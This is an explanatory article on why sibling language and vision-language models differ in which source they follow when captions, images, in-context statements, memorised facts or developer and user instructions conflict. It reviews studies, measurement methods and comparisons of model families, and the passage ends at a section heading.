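# Why sibling AI models trust different sources when the sources conflict

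## Conflicting sources, trust orderings and sibling models

A source conflict is an input in which two sources available to a language model support different answers or require incompatible actions. A simple case is a photograph of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat." In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), Hua, Yun and Pavlick built such pairs and asked models what the image showed or what the caption said. Text can also conflict with what a model learned in training. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), Yu, Merullo and Pavlick gave models the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model that learned "Warsaw" in training can give that answer or repeat "London" from the sentence. In a chat product, the conflict may be between people's instructions,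 as when the developer requires every reply to be JSON, a structured format that programs can parse, and the user asks for plain English. This is one of 41 such conflicts in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), by Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues.

Models resolve these conflicts differently, even sibling models, which have much of their development in common, such as a data set, a base model or a model family. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) compared two fine-tuned versions of the same base models. One version relied on memorised facts more than the base models did, and the other, on average, relied on them less.

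### How a model comes to have two sources

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The models discussed here are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads, which move information between input positions. Developers train them in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, whose data and intermediate versions are all public. A model that has not yet been fine-tuned is a base model. Post-training is all later training, usually instruction tuning on example answers, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check.

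Base and post-trained models are less distinct than their names suggest. Olmo 3's base model also went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, in which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning. So comparing a model before and after post-training does not always mean comparing one that has never seen an instruction with one that has.

A model's memory, or parametric memory, is the facts that training stores in its weights. Its context is everything in its input, including documents, captions, images and instructions. In the Poland example, Warsaw is in memory and London is in context. The model should not always trust one over the other. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final has Argentina in memory as the reigning champion, and Fouilhé and colleagues point out that it should trust a context reporting Spain's victory. But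 it should rely on its memory when an attacker has planted a falsehood in a web page.

A vision-language model can answer from text and images together. Most current ones consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model, according to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025). The encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. The connector converts those lists into the same kind of input that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes both the image and the caption.

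Connectors differ in how much they compress the image. The one in LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is a small two-layer network that keeps every patch. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes how Qwen2.5-VL merges each group of four neighbouring patches before a similar step. InstructBLIP's connector, a Q-Former, compresses the whole image into a short fixed set of vectors. According to *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026), BLIP-2, which introduced the design, used 32 queries to do this. The caption is not compressed in this way, so the language model may receive the two sources in very unequal detail.

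Chat models also distinguish between slots in their input. A chat template is a fixed pattern of markers and role names into which software places each message before the model reads it. The system message is the slot for the developer's instructions, and the user message is the slot for the user's requests. The network receives both as parts of one long input, and only the markers and their position distinguish them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues note that the template of Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, has no distinct system role and joins the developer's text to the user's turn. Conflicting developer and user instructions therefore reach that model within a single message.

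### Trust as evidence and trust as authority

The dog and Polish capital examples concern facts, so the caption, photograph, prompt and memory are all evidence that can be more or less reliable. "Answer in JSON" is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so the model has to settle whose instruction counts. Developers of chat models generally assume an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's. "Trust" therefore means weight as evidence in the factual examples and authority in the JSON example. A user's request may be perfectly clear and still lack the authority to override the developer. A model that follows captions over photographs will not necessarily follow users over developers, and the two habits may come from different parts of training. In both cases, "trust" describes the model's behaviour and does not imply that the model holds an opinion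 about its sources.

The question put to the model also matters. Hua and colleagues name the source they want ("What does the caption say?"), so a model that reports the photograph instead has answered incorrectly. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, leave the choice open. They ask what colour the sky is when a passage describes it as gray and a photograph shows it as blue, and they count neither answer as correct. Interference from an unwanted source differs from a preference between two permitted ones, and a model could show a lot of one and little of the other.

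### Measuring a trust ordering

A model's trust ordering describes which source it tends to follow when two disagree. It is measured over many conflicts because a single answer, such as one about Poland, is weak evidence of a tendency. Yu and colleagues paired every country in their list with every other country's capital, which gave 62,992 prompts.

The simplest measure is the share of conflicts in which a model follows a given source. Suppose a model sees 200 mislabelled photographs and is free to answer from either the caption or the photograph. It gives the caption's answer 130 times, the photograph's answer 50 times and some other answer 20 times. The caption's share is 130/200, or 65%, but it rises to 130/180, or 72%, if the 20 other answers are left out. Studies differ on whether to leave out such answers, so their percentages are not always directly comparable. Balp-Straffon and colleagues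 count them in their System Compliance Rate, which is the fraction of all replies to a conflict that follow the system message and not the user message. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.96 across their eight models.

A share records who won but not by how much. For that, one can read the probabilities directly and take the log-odds between the two answers:

log-odds = ln [ P(answer from source A) / P(answer from source B) ]

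Say a model gives a probability of 0.60 to London, the answer in the context, and 0.20 to Warsaw, the answer from memory, with the rest spread over other words. The log-odds for context over memory are ln(0.60/0.20) = ln 3, about 1.10. If the two probabilities were swapped, the log-odds would be −1.10. The sign shows which source the model favors, the size shows how strongly, and zero is a tie. Barua and colleagues convert the log-odds, s, back into a probability with 1/(1 + e^−s). Here that gives 0.75, the probability of London if London and Warsaw were the only choices. They also average each answer's log-probability over its tokens so that long answers are not penalized for their length.

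The two measures can give opposite orderings. Suppose a model faces ten conflicts between a text and an image. In nine, the log-odds favour the text by 0.2, and in the tenth they favour the image by 4. The text wins 90% of the conflicts, but the average log-odds are (9 × 0.2 − 4)/10 = −0.22, which favours the image. Both summaries are correct, but the share alone cannot distinguish a model with many near-ties from one with a strong preference for one source.

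The scoring method affects the measured rate of in-context answers more than the rate of memorised answers. Fouilhé and colleagues scored 31 models twice, once by the text each model wrote and once by whether the memorised or the in-context answer had the higher probability. The rates of memorised answers from the two methods had a correlation of about 0.98. For in-context answers the correlation was about 0.73, mainly because models sometimes wrote a third answer, which a comparison of two probabilities cannot detect.

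A model's choice between conflicting sources is evidence of trust only if the model could have answered from either source alone. The smaller models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested almost never answered from memory when the prompt named a false author for a book. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author even without a conflict, so they had no memory to set against the prompt. The other studies run similar checks. Hua and colleagues show the model the image or the caption alone, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues give one instruction at a time. All eight of the models in the latter study obeyed these single instructions at least 94% of the time.

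Even with such checks, both measures mix two quantities. Evidence strength is how far one source, shown alone, moves the model towards an answer (in log-odds). Integration weight is the factor by which the model multiplies that evidence when it combines it with another source. Similarly, when two instructions conflict, the model may favour one of them wherever it appears. Balp-Straffon and colleagues address this with a same-channel control that puts both instructions in the user message.

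### Degrees of kinship

The closest siblings learn from the same data and differ only in random seed or in size. The standard example is Pythia, a set of research models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. If two of these models rank memory and context differently, the content of the training data cannot be the reason. But the sizes differ in more than parameter count. The learning rate falls from 10 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest model to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest. A larger model is also not always deeper, since the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, while the one-billion-parameter model has 16 layers of twice the width.

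*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the suite to ten training runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, changing only the seeds for the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. Runs of the same size generally had similar accuracy, but two runs agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models were small and the questions were ordinary test questions rather than source conflicts, so the figure does not carry over directly. Still, a released model is normally the product of one run, so if two released siblings differ on a handful of conflicts, the cause may be chance in training. Ruling that out takes several runs of each model.

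Models with the same base and different post-training share architecture, pretraining data and pretraining seed, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Olmo 3 again offers the fullest set of such models. From one base model, Ettinger and colleagues produced Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies the 7-billion-parameter base and twelve checkpoints (saved versions) descended from it. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three lines from the same base, as well as OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of post-training. Researchers can use those checkpoints to look for the stage at which a behaviour changes.

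It is still unclear which part of post-training caused the difference between Think and Instruct. The models differ in their example answers, their preference pairs and whether they reason in writing before answering. The effect of written reasoning can be isolated. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* also tests the Think models with an empty block in place of the reasoning, which removes the written reasoning without changing the weights.

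Ministral 3, from the French company Mistral, has the same branching. *Ministral 3* (2026) explains that the Instruct and Reasoning versions at each size both start from that size's base model. The sizes are also related to each other. Mistral cut its 14-billion-parameter model out of a larger parent, cut the 8-billion model out of an intermediate version of the 14-billion one, and repeated the step for the 3-billion model, using the parent as the teacher throughout. If all three sizes show the same trust ordering, they may have inherited it, so the match is weaker support than a match among three separately trained models.

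Successive models in a family often have less in common than their shared name and developer suggest. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a rare record of the steps between two such models, LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, with test results after each change. On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about images, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 809.6. Adding a data set of short questions and answers raised the score to 1197.0, a clearer instruction about answer format raised it to 1323.8, and a new connector then raised it to 1355.2. The data mattered far more than the connector for this score, although the gain from each step may depend on the steps before it. If the paper had covered only the first and last models, readers could not have told which change mattered most. Most families are documented only in that way, so a comparison of Gemma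 3 with Gemma 4 reflects every change Google made between the two, possibly including the chat template.

The most loosely related siblings are rival models built from similar public data. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP both build on the language model Vicuna, and their training data overlap. *InstructBLIP* (2023) lists 26 public data sets, including LLaVA-Instruct-150K, which LLaVA's developers created. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on several of the question-answering sets that InstructBLIP used. These similarities rule out very few explanations for a difference between the two models, because the models also have different connectors and accept images of different resolutions. InstructBLIP's connector learned from 129 million image-text pairs, compared with 558,000 for LLaVA-1.5's. During instruction tuning, InstructBLIP's developers trained only the Q-Former, while LLaVA-1.5's developers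 also trained the language model.

The connector is the most visible difference, but *LLaVA-UHD v4* calls the evidence on connectors contradictory even for plain accuracy. One study attributes large gains to the connector's design, while another finds its effect almost negligible next to that of image resolution and the number of visual tokens. Liu and colleagues wrote that the root cause of the different abilities of the original LLaVA and InstructBLIP "remains elusive", because the models differed in both architecture and training data. If LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP respond differently to a false caption, the cause could be any of the differences above, some combination of them, or the seed.

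## Released vision-language models compared: text against image

A common way to study which sources models trust is to give several released models the same conflicting sources and compare their answers. For vision-language models, the sources are usually a picture and a text about it. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models and described a "blind faith in text." Hua and colleagues, also in 2025, tested four and concluded that some have a blind faith in the image instead. Both groups may be right, because they tested different models and asked different questions.

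### Asking for one named source

Hua and colleagues tested four models with 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-OneVision (a later LLaVA model) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The photographs came from five image-recognition data sets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, while ImageNet100 and Pascal VOC contain ordinary photographs of objects and animals. CUB-Color, which the researchers built from a collection of bird photographs, uses the bird's main colour as the label. For each photograph, they picked a random wrong label and put it in a caption such as "This is an image of a deer." They then asked a question that named one of the two sources, and the model chose from five options that always included both the photograph's label and the caption's.

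In almost every case, the models were less accurate when given both sources than when given only the one they were asked about, and most wrong answers matched the other source's label. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption than when asked about the image, so they lean towards the image. The caption misled LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet100 and CUB-Color. Qwen2.5-VL's behaviour depended on the data set. When asked about the image, it was right 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC and 88.3% on ImageNet100, but only 34.5% on CIFAR-10 and 31.4% on CIFAR-100. When asked about the caption, it scored between 78.1% and 98.4% on all five data sets.

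The tiny CIFAR pictures may be weak evidence. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, blurred the images in a test of the newer Qwen3-VL. The heaviest blur cut the model's accuracy on the image alone from 85.4% to 65.1%, but it cut the share of conflicts in which the model followed the image from 47.3% to 3.2%. So a model may almost always follow a clear text over a picture it can still read fairly well. If Qwen2.5-VL behaves the same way, its apparent trust in CIFAR captions is due as much to the pictures as to the model.

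### Which source dominates inside the model

A model might report the wrong source because it has lost the information from the right one. To check this, Hua and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from the network's internal values. On Pascal VOC, the probes for the photograph's class and the caption's class were both highly accurate after the early layers, whichever source the question named. A third probe, for whether the photograph and caption agreed, approached 100% accuracy in the final layers. The models had therefore kept both answers, along with a signal that the two conflicted.

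The models differed in how strongly each source organised their internal values. The researchers measured this with K-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of groups by similarity, using as many groups as the data set had classes. For example, a set of dog photographs might have captions that name cats, cars and boats. The photograph dominates the model's internal values if the algorithm puts all these items in one group, and the caption dominates if it groups them by the object the caption names.

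The V-measure scores, from 0 to 1, how closely such groups match a set of labels. Hua and colleagues calculated it for the photographs' labels and for the captions' labels, then subtracted the unrequested source's score from the requested source's score. When asked about the photograph, Qwen2.5-VL did well on Pascal VOC, where the gap between the two scores was +0.567, and badly on CIFAR-100, where it was −0.277. Across all 40 combinations of model, data set and requested source, the gap correlated with accuracy at r = 0.94.

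That correlation is not very surprising, because it comes from the last layer. The model computes its answer from that layer, so inputs that are about to receive the same answer should already resemble one another there. The layer-by-layer results are more informative. On CIFAR-100, Qwen2.5-VL's internal values grouped by caption whether the question asked about the caption or the image, while on Pascal VOC they regrouped to match the source the question named.

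Hua and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They multiplied the output of one head at a time, at the last position of the prompt, by factors from −10 to 10 and recorded how Qwen2.5-VL's answers changed on Pascal VOC. Some heads, which they call router heads, favoured the source named in the question. Others, called promotion heads, favoured the image or the caption regardless of the question. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, after they multiplied the output of one head of each kind by ten.

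| Head amplified | Pascal VOC, asked for image | Pascal VOC, asked for caption | CIFAR-10, asked for image | CIFAR-10, asked for caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| Router | 95.2 | 92.3 | 44.5 | 98.1 |
| Image promotion | 96.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 90.5 |
| Caption promotion | 73.5 | 96.3 | 24.8 | 99.3 |

The heads kept their roles on data sets other than the one where the researchers found them, except that on CUB-Color the router head lowered accuracy on captions by 4.9 points. The heads also changed the grouping. Amplifying the image promotion head moved the CIFAR-10 gap from −0.185 to −0.016. Even with that head amplified, the model was wrong about more than half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so no single one of these heads controls the outcome. The intervention results are for Qwen2.5-VL, so they help explain how that model chooses but not why InstructBLIP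 chooses differently.

### Opposite leans on CLEVR-CONFLICT

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* introduces CLEVR-CONFLICT, a data set in which each item pairs an image with a text that contradicts it and the correct answer is known. Two open models leaned strongly in opposite directions, with LLaVA-v1.6 following the image in 9.2% of these conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. The findings also held on everyday photographs from COCO, a widely used image collection.

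Pan and colleagues used patching to trace the difference. In its basic form, patching means running a model on one input, storing the output of a single component and inserting it into a run on another input. If the answer changes, that component has a causal effect on it. Pan and colleagues took each attention head's output from a run with only the image and from a run with only the text, then inserted each output separately into a run with both. A head gets a high score only if its image-only output moves the log-odds towards the image's answer and its text-only output moves them towards the text's.

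On CLEVR-CONFLICT, patching identified the connector as the point where visual information enters and affects the answer. This result was almost inevitable, because the connector is the only path from the image encoder to the language model in both models. The result does not mean that the connector determines how much weight the image gets relative to the text.

The two models also reached their answers at different depths. The researchers measured this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the values in an earlier layer to show the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. LLaVA-v1.6's answer settled in the middle layers, while Qwen2.5-VL's switched sharply in the late layers. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) uses the same kind of method and traces models' wrong text-based answers to a late shift towards the text.

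Finally, the researchers replaced MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each input position separately, in the layers where each model's choice between text and image becomes fixed. This flipped 73.3% of the cases in which Qwen2.5-VL had followed the text, but only 23.4% of LLaVA-v1.6's. They attribute the difference to architecture. Replacing the MLPs removes most of the cause if a model makes its choice in a few layers, but if the choice is spread over many, the remaining layers still push the output towards the text.

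However, the percentages have very different bases, which suggests another explanation. Qwen2.5-VL followed the text in at most 19.3% of conflicts. Those cases went against its usual preference, so many may have been close enough for a small disturbance to flip. LLaVA-v1.6 may have followed the text in as many as 90.8%, probably including many that it decided by a wide margin. The replacement flipped at most about 14% of all conflicts for Qwen2.5-VL and 21% for LLaVA-v1.6. Comparing only cases with similar starting log-odds would show how much of the gap is architectural.

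The MLPs pushed towards the text only when a conflicting text was present, so they did not have a constant bias towards language. The paper therefore describes them as an amplifier that depends on context.

### How general is "blind faith in text"?

Deng and colleagues gave models an image with an accompanying text and asked ordinary questions about the image, without saying which source to report. The images were everyday photographs (the VQAv2 data set), documents (DocVQA) and mathematical figures (MathVista). GPT-4o wrote one text that supported the right answer and another that supported a wrong one. In a fourth task, the models had to identify the brand behind a web page from a screenshot and the page's HTML code, where a phishing site can insert a false name. The researchers included a sentence before the text warning that the text might contain errors.

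Their main measure, the text preference ratio, is the percentage of answers that match the text, out of all answers that match either the text or the image. They counted only items that the model answered differently when given the image alone and when given the text alone, so that the two sources conflicted for that model. The table gives the ratio for seven of the ten models when the text was false.

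| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4 | 52.1 | 80.3 | 7.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 67.6 | 82.7 | 67.6 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |

"Blind faith" describes the LLaVA-NeXT models well, but not Claude Sonnet. Across the ten models and four tasks, the text preference ratio exceeds 50% in 23 of 40 cases: eight models on mathematics, seven on photographs, five on documents and three on web pages. Models from the same developer also differ. Given a photograph and a false description, Claude Haiku usually followed the description, while Claude Sonnet usually followed the photograph.

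The ratio can understate how much false text lowers accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio on photographs was only 29.2%, but the false texts cut its accuracy from 85.5% to 50.8%. Many of its answers probably matched neither source, and the ratio excludes those.

Deng and colleagues also varied the prompt. Putting the text before the image increased the text preference of Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model. Instructions had little effect on Qwen2-VL-7B, whose average ratio was 16.8% with an instruction to focus on the text and 14.2% with an instruction to focus on the image.

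Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a similar majority with a different design in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*. Their benchmark, MC², has 2,000 conflicts between a COCO photograph and a passage that fits the scene except on the point in question. The passages had to be easy enough for weak models to understand, and every model tested scored above 95% when it received only one source. The researchers wanted to exclude the effect of memory, which *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests directly against images. Each model saw every two-choice question twice, with the answers in a different order, and the researchers discarded the item if the model's choice changed.

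Most of the 20 open models preferred the text. LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the image in only 13.4% of the conflicts counted. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 leaned slightly toward the image. On a random sample of 100 conflicts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the image 56.3% of the time and InternVL3-14B 52.3%, but the sample is too small to clearly distinguish either figure from an even split.

Larger models in a family tended to follow the image more. Zhang and colleagues saw this in all five families whose sizes they compared, and Deng and colleagues saw it in LLaVA-NeXT, whose text preference on photographs fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 67.6% at 34 billion. The LLaVA-NeXT models differ in more than size, since the largest uses a language model from the Yi family while the 13-billion-parameter version uses Vicuna.

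Differences in visual ability may also explain why some models follow the image more often than others. Among ten models, Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.964 between the share of conflicts in which a model followed the image and its average score on seven tests of visual understanding. All of these models could read the MC² images with over 95% accuracy, but the strength of the evidence they got from the images could still differ greatly. One model may give the right answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.999, and both count as correct. The stronger models may follow the image more often because they get stronger evidence from it, even if all the models weigh images and text the same way.

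### Harder questions and different tasks

Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, varied the difficulty of the question. They tested Qwen2-VL at 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on five tasks, and told the models to use both sources. In one task, the image showed a network of points and lines, the text listed its connections in a table, and the question was whether two points were connected. The researchers changed the table just enough to reverse the answer. The models tended to follow the table when the network had few lines, but most relied entirely on the image when it had 32 or more.

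The models showed a similar pattern when finding the roots of a polynomial. They followed the formula when the polynomial had degree 1 and followed the graph more often as the degree rose. On science questions, the share of answers that followed the text also fell as difficulty rose, but the models got many of the harder questions wrong even when the sources agreed, so the rise in image-following is less clear there. Difficulty had no consistent effect on which source the Qwen models followed when asked whether a function was convex.

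The shift towards images may reflect how easy they are to read rather than a change in trust. A path that is hard to trace through a large table of numbers may still be visible in a drawing. Pezeshkpour and colleagues kept only items that a model had answered correctly when both sources agreed, but a model can pass that check using only one source. GPT-4o favoured the image on the networks and the polynomials, and on both it did better from the image alone than from the text alone. But Qwen2-VL-72B favoured the text on convexity even though it did better there from the image alone, so its choices do not depend only on which source it reads more accurately.

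Pezeshkpour and colleagues scored each model by subtracting the percentage of answers that followed the text from the percentage that followed the image. Scores ranged from +56.8 to −85.1 depending on the model and the task, and siblings sometimes had scores of opposite sign. On the science questions, Qwen2-VL-7B favoured the image and Qwen2-VL-72B the text, the reverse of the usual trend with size. GPT-4o favoured the image and GPT-4o mini the text, both on the science questions and on descriptions of where objects stand in a photograph. The science set had only 99 questions, so the differences between siblings there are weaker evidence than the difference on photographs, which used 846.

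Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, found that the same models can be affected more by degraded text in one task and by a degraded image in another. They made either the image or the text harder to read and measured how far each model's log-odds moved towards the source left clear. When the image showed one arithmetic problem in printed words and the text gave another, five of six open models moved further when the text was degraded than when the image was. When a chart contradicted a written report, all six moved further when the chart was degraded. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash did too, judged by their written answers.

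The reversal remained when pictures of plain tables replaced the charts, so bars and axes were not the cause. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the two sets still differ in other ways. For example, the report states the relevant number outright, while a reader has to find it in the chart. They also measured a model's sensitivity to a damaged source, which is separate from its preference when both sources are clear.

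### Do the studies disagree?

Hua and colleagues and Deng and colleagues tested no models in common, so their two "blind faith" results cannot directly contradict each other. Other pairs of studies do share models. The next table covers conflicts in which the model could use either source. Among answers that matched either the image or the text, it gives the share that matched the image, except where noted.

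| Model | Study | Image's share |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6, also called LLaVA-NeXT | *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* | 9% of conflicts |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Deng and colleagues, photographs | 14% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Deng and colleagues, photographs | 71% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Zhang and colleagues | 15% of all answers |
| Qwen2.5-VL | *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* | 81% of conflicts |
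| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Zhang and colleagues, 100 conflicts | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Pan and colleagues | 37% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Zhang and colleagues, 100 conflicts | 25% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Pan and colleagues | 38% |

The finding that LLaVA-v1.6 favours text over images seems reliable, since it appears in two studies that used different pictures and texts. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured text in MC² and, on some data sets, in the tests by Hua and colleagues.

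LLaVA-OneVision is harder to classify. It leaned towards the image in Hua and colleagues' tests and towards the text in MC², and it was the most balanced of three models in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (2025). The texts are a better explanation for the difference between the first two results than the wording of the question. Hua and colleagues used a bare label that was often absurd for the picture, while the MC² passages describe the scene plausibly and contradict it on one point. It may be reasonable for a model to give the plausible passages more weight. The wording does not explain the difference, because Hua and colleagues found the lean towards the image by asking for the caption, which should make a model follow the text more than an open question does.

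The studies disagree most clearly about Qwen2-VL-7B. Deng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both showed it everyday photographs with a false text written by a language model, but it mostly followed the image in one study and the text in the other. Deng and colleagues warned Qwen2-VL-7B that the text might be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues gave it two options to choose from. Either difference could have affected the results, and neither group tested the other's format. The two figures also have different denominators, but that cannot explain so large a gap.

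Studies of Qwen2.5-VL conflict even though their materials appear to overlap. Pan and colleagues extended MC² with passages that agree with the images, and found that Qwen2.5-VL followed the image in 32.7% of conflicts and the text in 55.3%. InternVL3's preference also reversed, with 30.1% for the image and 56.8% for the text. Scoring is a likely reason. The models' accuracy on the image alone was between 82.5% and 86.8% in Pan and colleagues' tests, but more than 95% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues also discarded answers that changed with the order of the options, and those are probably the near-ties. When a model is close to an even split, such choices can determine which source it appears to favor.

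Any claim about which source one of these models trusts more therefore needs to describe the conflict. So far, LLaVA-v1.6 has followed text. Qwen2.5-VL follows images on CLEVR-CONFLICT but not on CIFAR.

### Why released models cannot isolate a cause

Even when two models reliably differ, it is hard to say why. LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL differ in encoder, connector, language model, training data and fine-tuning, so we can't attribute the gap between 9.2% and 80.7% to any one of these.

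The results of Hua and colleagues across several models weaken the explanation that the type of connector alone determines whether a model leans towards the image or the text. InstructBLIP has a Q-Former and LLaVA-OneVision a small two-layer network, yet both lean towards the image. LLaVA-1.5 has the same type of connector as LLaVA-OneVision but leans towards the text on some sets. The connector may still contribute to the lean.

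Internal evidence from patching and amplification can show that a head or layer affects a finished model's choice, but not why training gave that component its role. Two models with the same architecture could develop promotion heads in different layers, or with different strengths, because their training data differed. So if an article attributes a difference to "architecture" because the choice occurs at different depths in two networks, the difference may actually come from training.

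Steering can change which source a model follows without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues measured how a model's internal values differed between prompts telling it to use the image and prompts telling it to use the text. They then added that difference to the model's internal values on new conflicts. This increased the share of answers that followed the source each model had used less, from 15.3% to 48.1% for the image in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 35.4% to 63.6% for the text in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

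Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence about training because the architecture stays fixed. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples, some with accurate texts and others with false or irrelevant ones. Accuracy on photographs paired with false texts rose from 28.7% to 71.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 50.8% to 82.7% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Zhang and colleagues trained three models against their original preferences. A larger proportion of conflict examples produced a larger shift, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B shifted more than Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the same data.

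A small amount of training can therefore change which source a model follows, but this does not establish whether data of this kind caused the original differences. Deng and colleagues offer a derivation that links the preference for text to the large surplus of pure text in training. However, all the open models in these comparisons, including those that follow the image, start from a language model trained on text. The surplus can explain why one model favours text more than another only if its size or effect differs between them. None of these comparisons varies the surplus while holding the rest of the model fixed.

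## Released models compared: context against memory

Text-only language models have no image encoder or connector, so comparisons between them don't have to account for differences in those parts, as comparisons of vision-language models do. Researchers usually give a model a false statement, ask about the fact it contradicts, and count how often the model answers from the statement and how often from memory.

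### Size, frequency and missing knowledge

In 2023, Yu and colleagues ran their capitals test on Pythia and GPT-2. Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each country and city appears in its 210 million documents. The models gave the memorised capital more often when the country appeared often in the corpus. They were also less likely to repeat the false capital when it was a frequently mentioned city, such as Beijing, than when it was a rarely mentioned one, such as Palikir. Larger models relied on memory more, up to the largest size tested, 2.8 billion parameters.

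Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test on 31 models: seven from Pythia, four from GPT-2, eleven from Qwen3 and nine from Ministral 3. They wrote 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries and about 1,900 more on five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or founded a company. Every model received the same plain text with no chat template, so differences in templates could not be mistaken for differences between models. But the chat and reasoning models therefore had to work in an unfamiliar format, and they had only ten tokens for an answer.

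Across all the models and kinds of fact, the rank correlation between model size and the rate of memorised answers was 0.53. The correlation averaged 0.85 in the Qwen3 base models and 0.50 in Pythia, though in Pythia it was negative for company headquarters (−0.56).

Larger models also know more, so a correlation with size does not show that they trust their memory more. To separate the two, Fouilhé and colleagues asked the models for each fact without a false statement in the prompt. Pythia's accuracy rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. The memorisation ratio, a common measure, divides the number of memorised answers by the number that match either memory or context. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio may only mean that the model never knew the fact.

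Much of the size effect probably reflects differences in what the models knew. The correlations with size were lowest for capitals (0.48) and official languages (0.43), and models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew 85% or more of these. For the other four kinds of fact, which small models often did not know, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.81.

In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised capital was a more frequent answer for countries that are mentioned more often. Pythia-12B gave it for 10.9% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 74.5% of prompts about the most-mentioned tenth. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the correlation between how often a country is mentioned and how often the model gave its memorised capital was close to zero. Qwen and Mistral do not publish their training data, so Fouilhé and colleagues used general word-frequency scores in place of corpus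 counts.

Qwen3-14B used its memory at most 2.4% of the time in any frequency group with this prompt, so any frequency effect would have been small. The base version of the same model also showed no frequency effect, but it gave memorised answers 21% to 32% of the time in every group, so low use of memory does not explain its result. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3, reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens against Pythia's 300 billion, may store even rare capitals firmly. Alternatively, the word-frequency scores may be a poor guide to Qwen's data. Either explanation must also account for model size, because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model reportedly had the same amount of training data and showed a strong effect on the same scores, from 2.0% to 65.9%.

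### Pythia: one corpus, different answers

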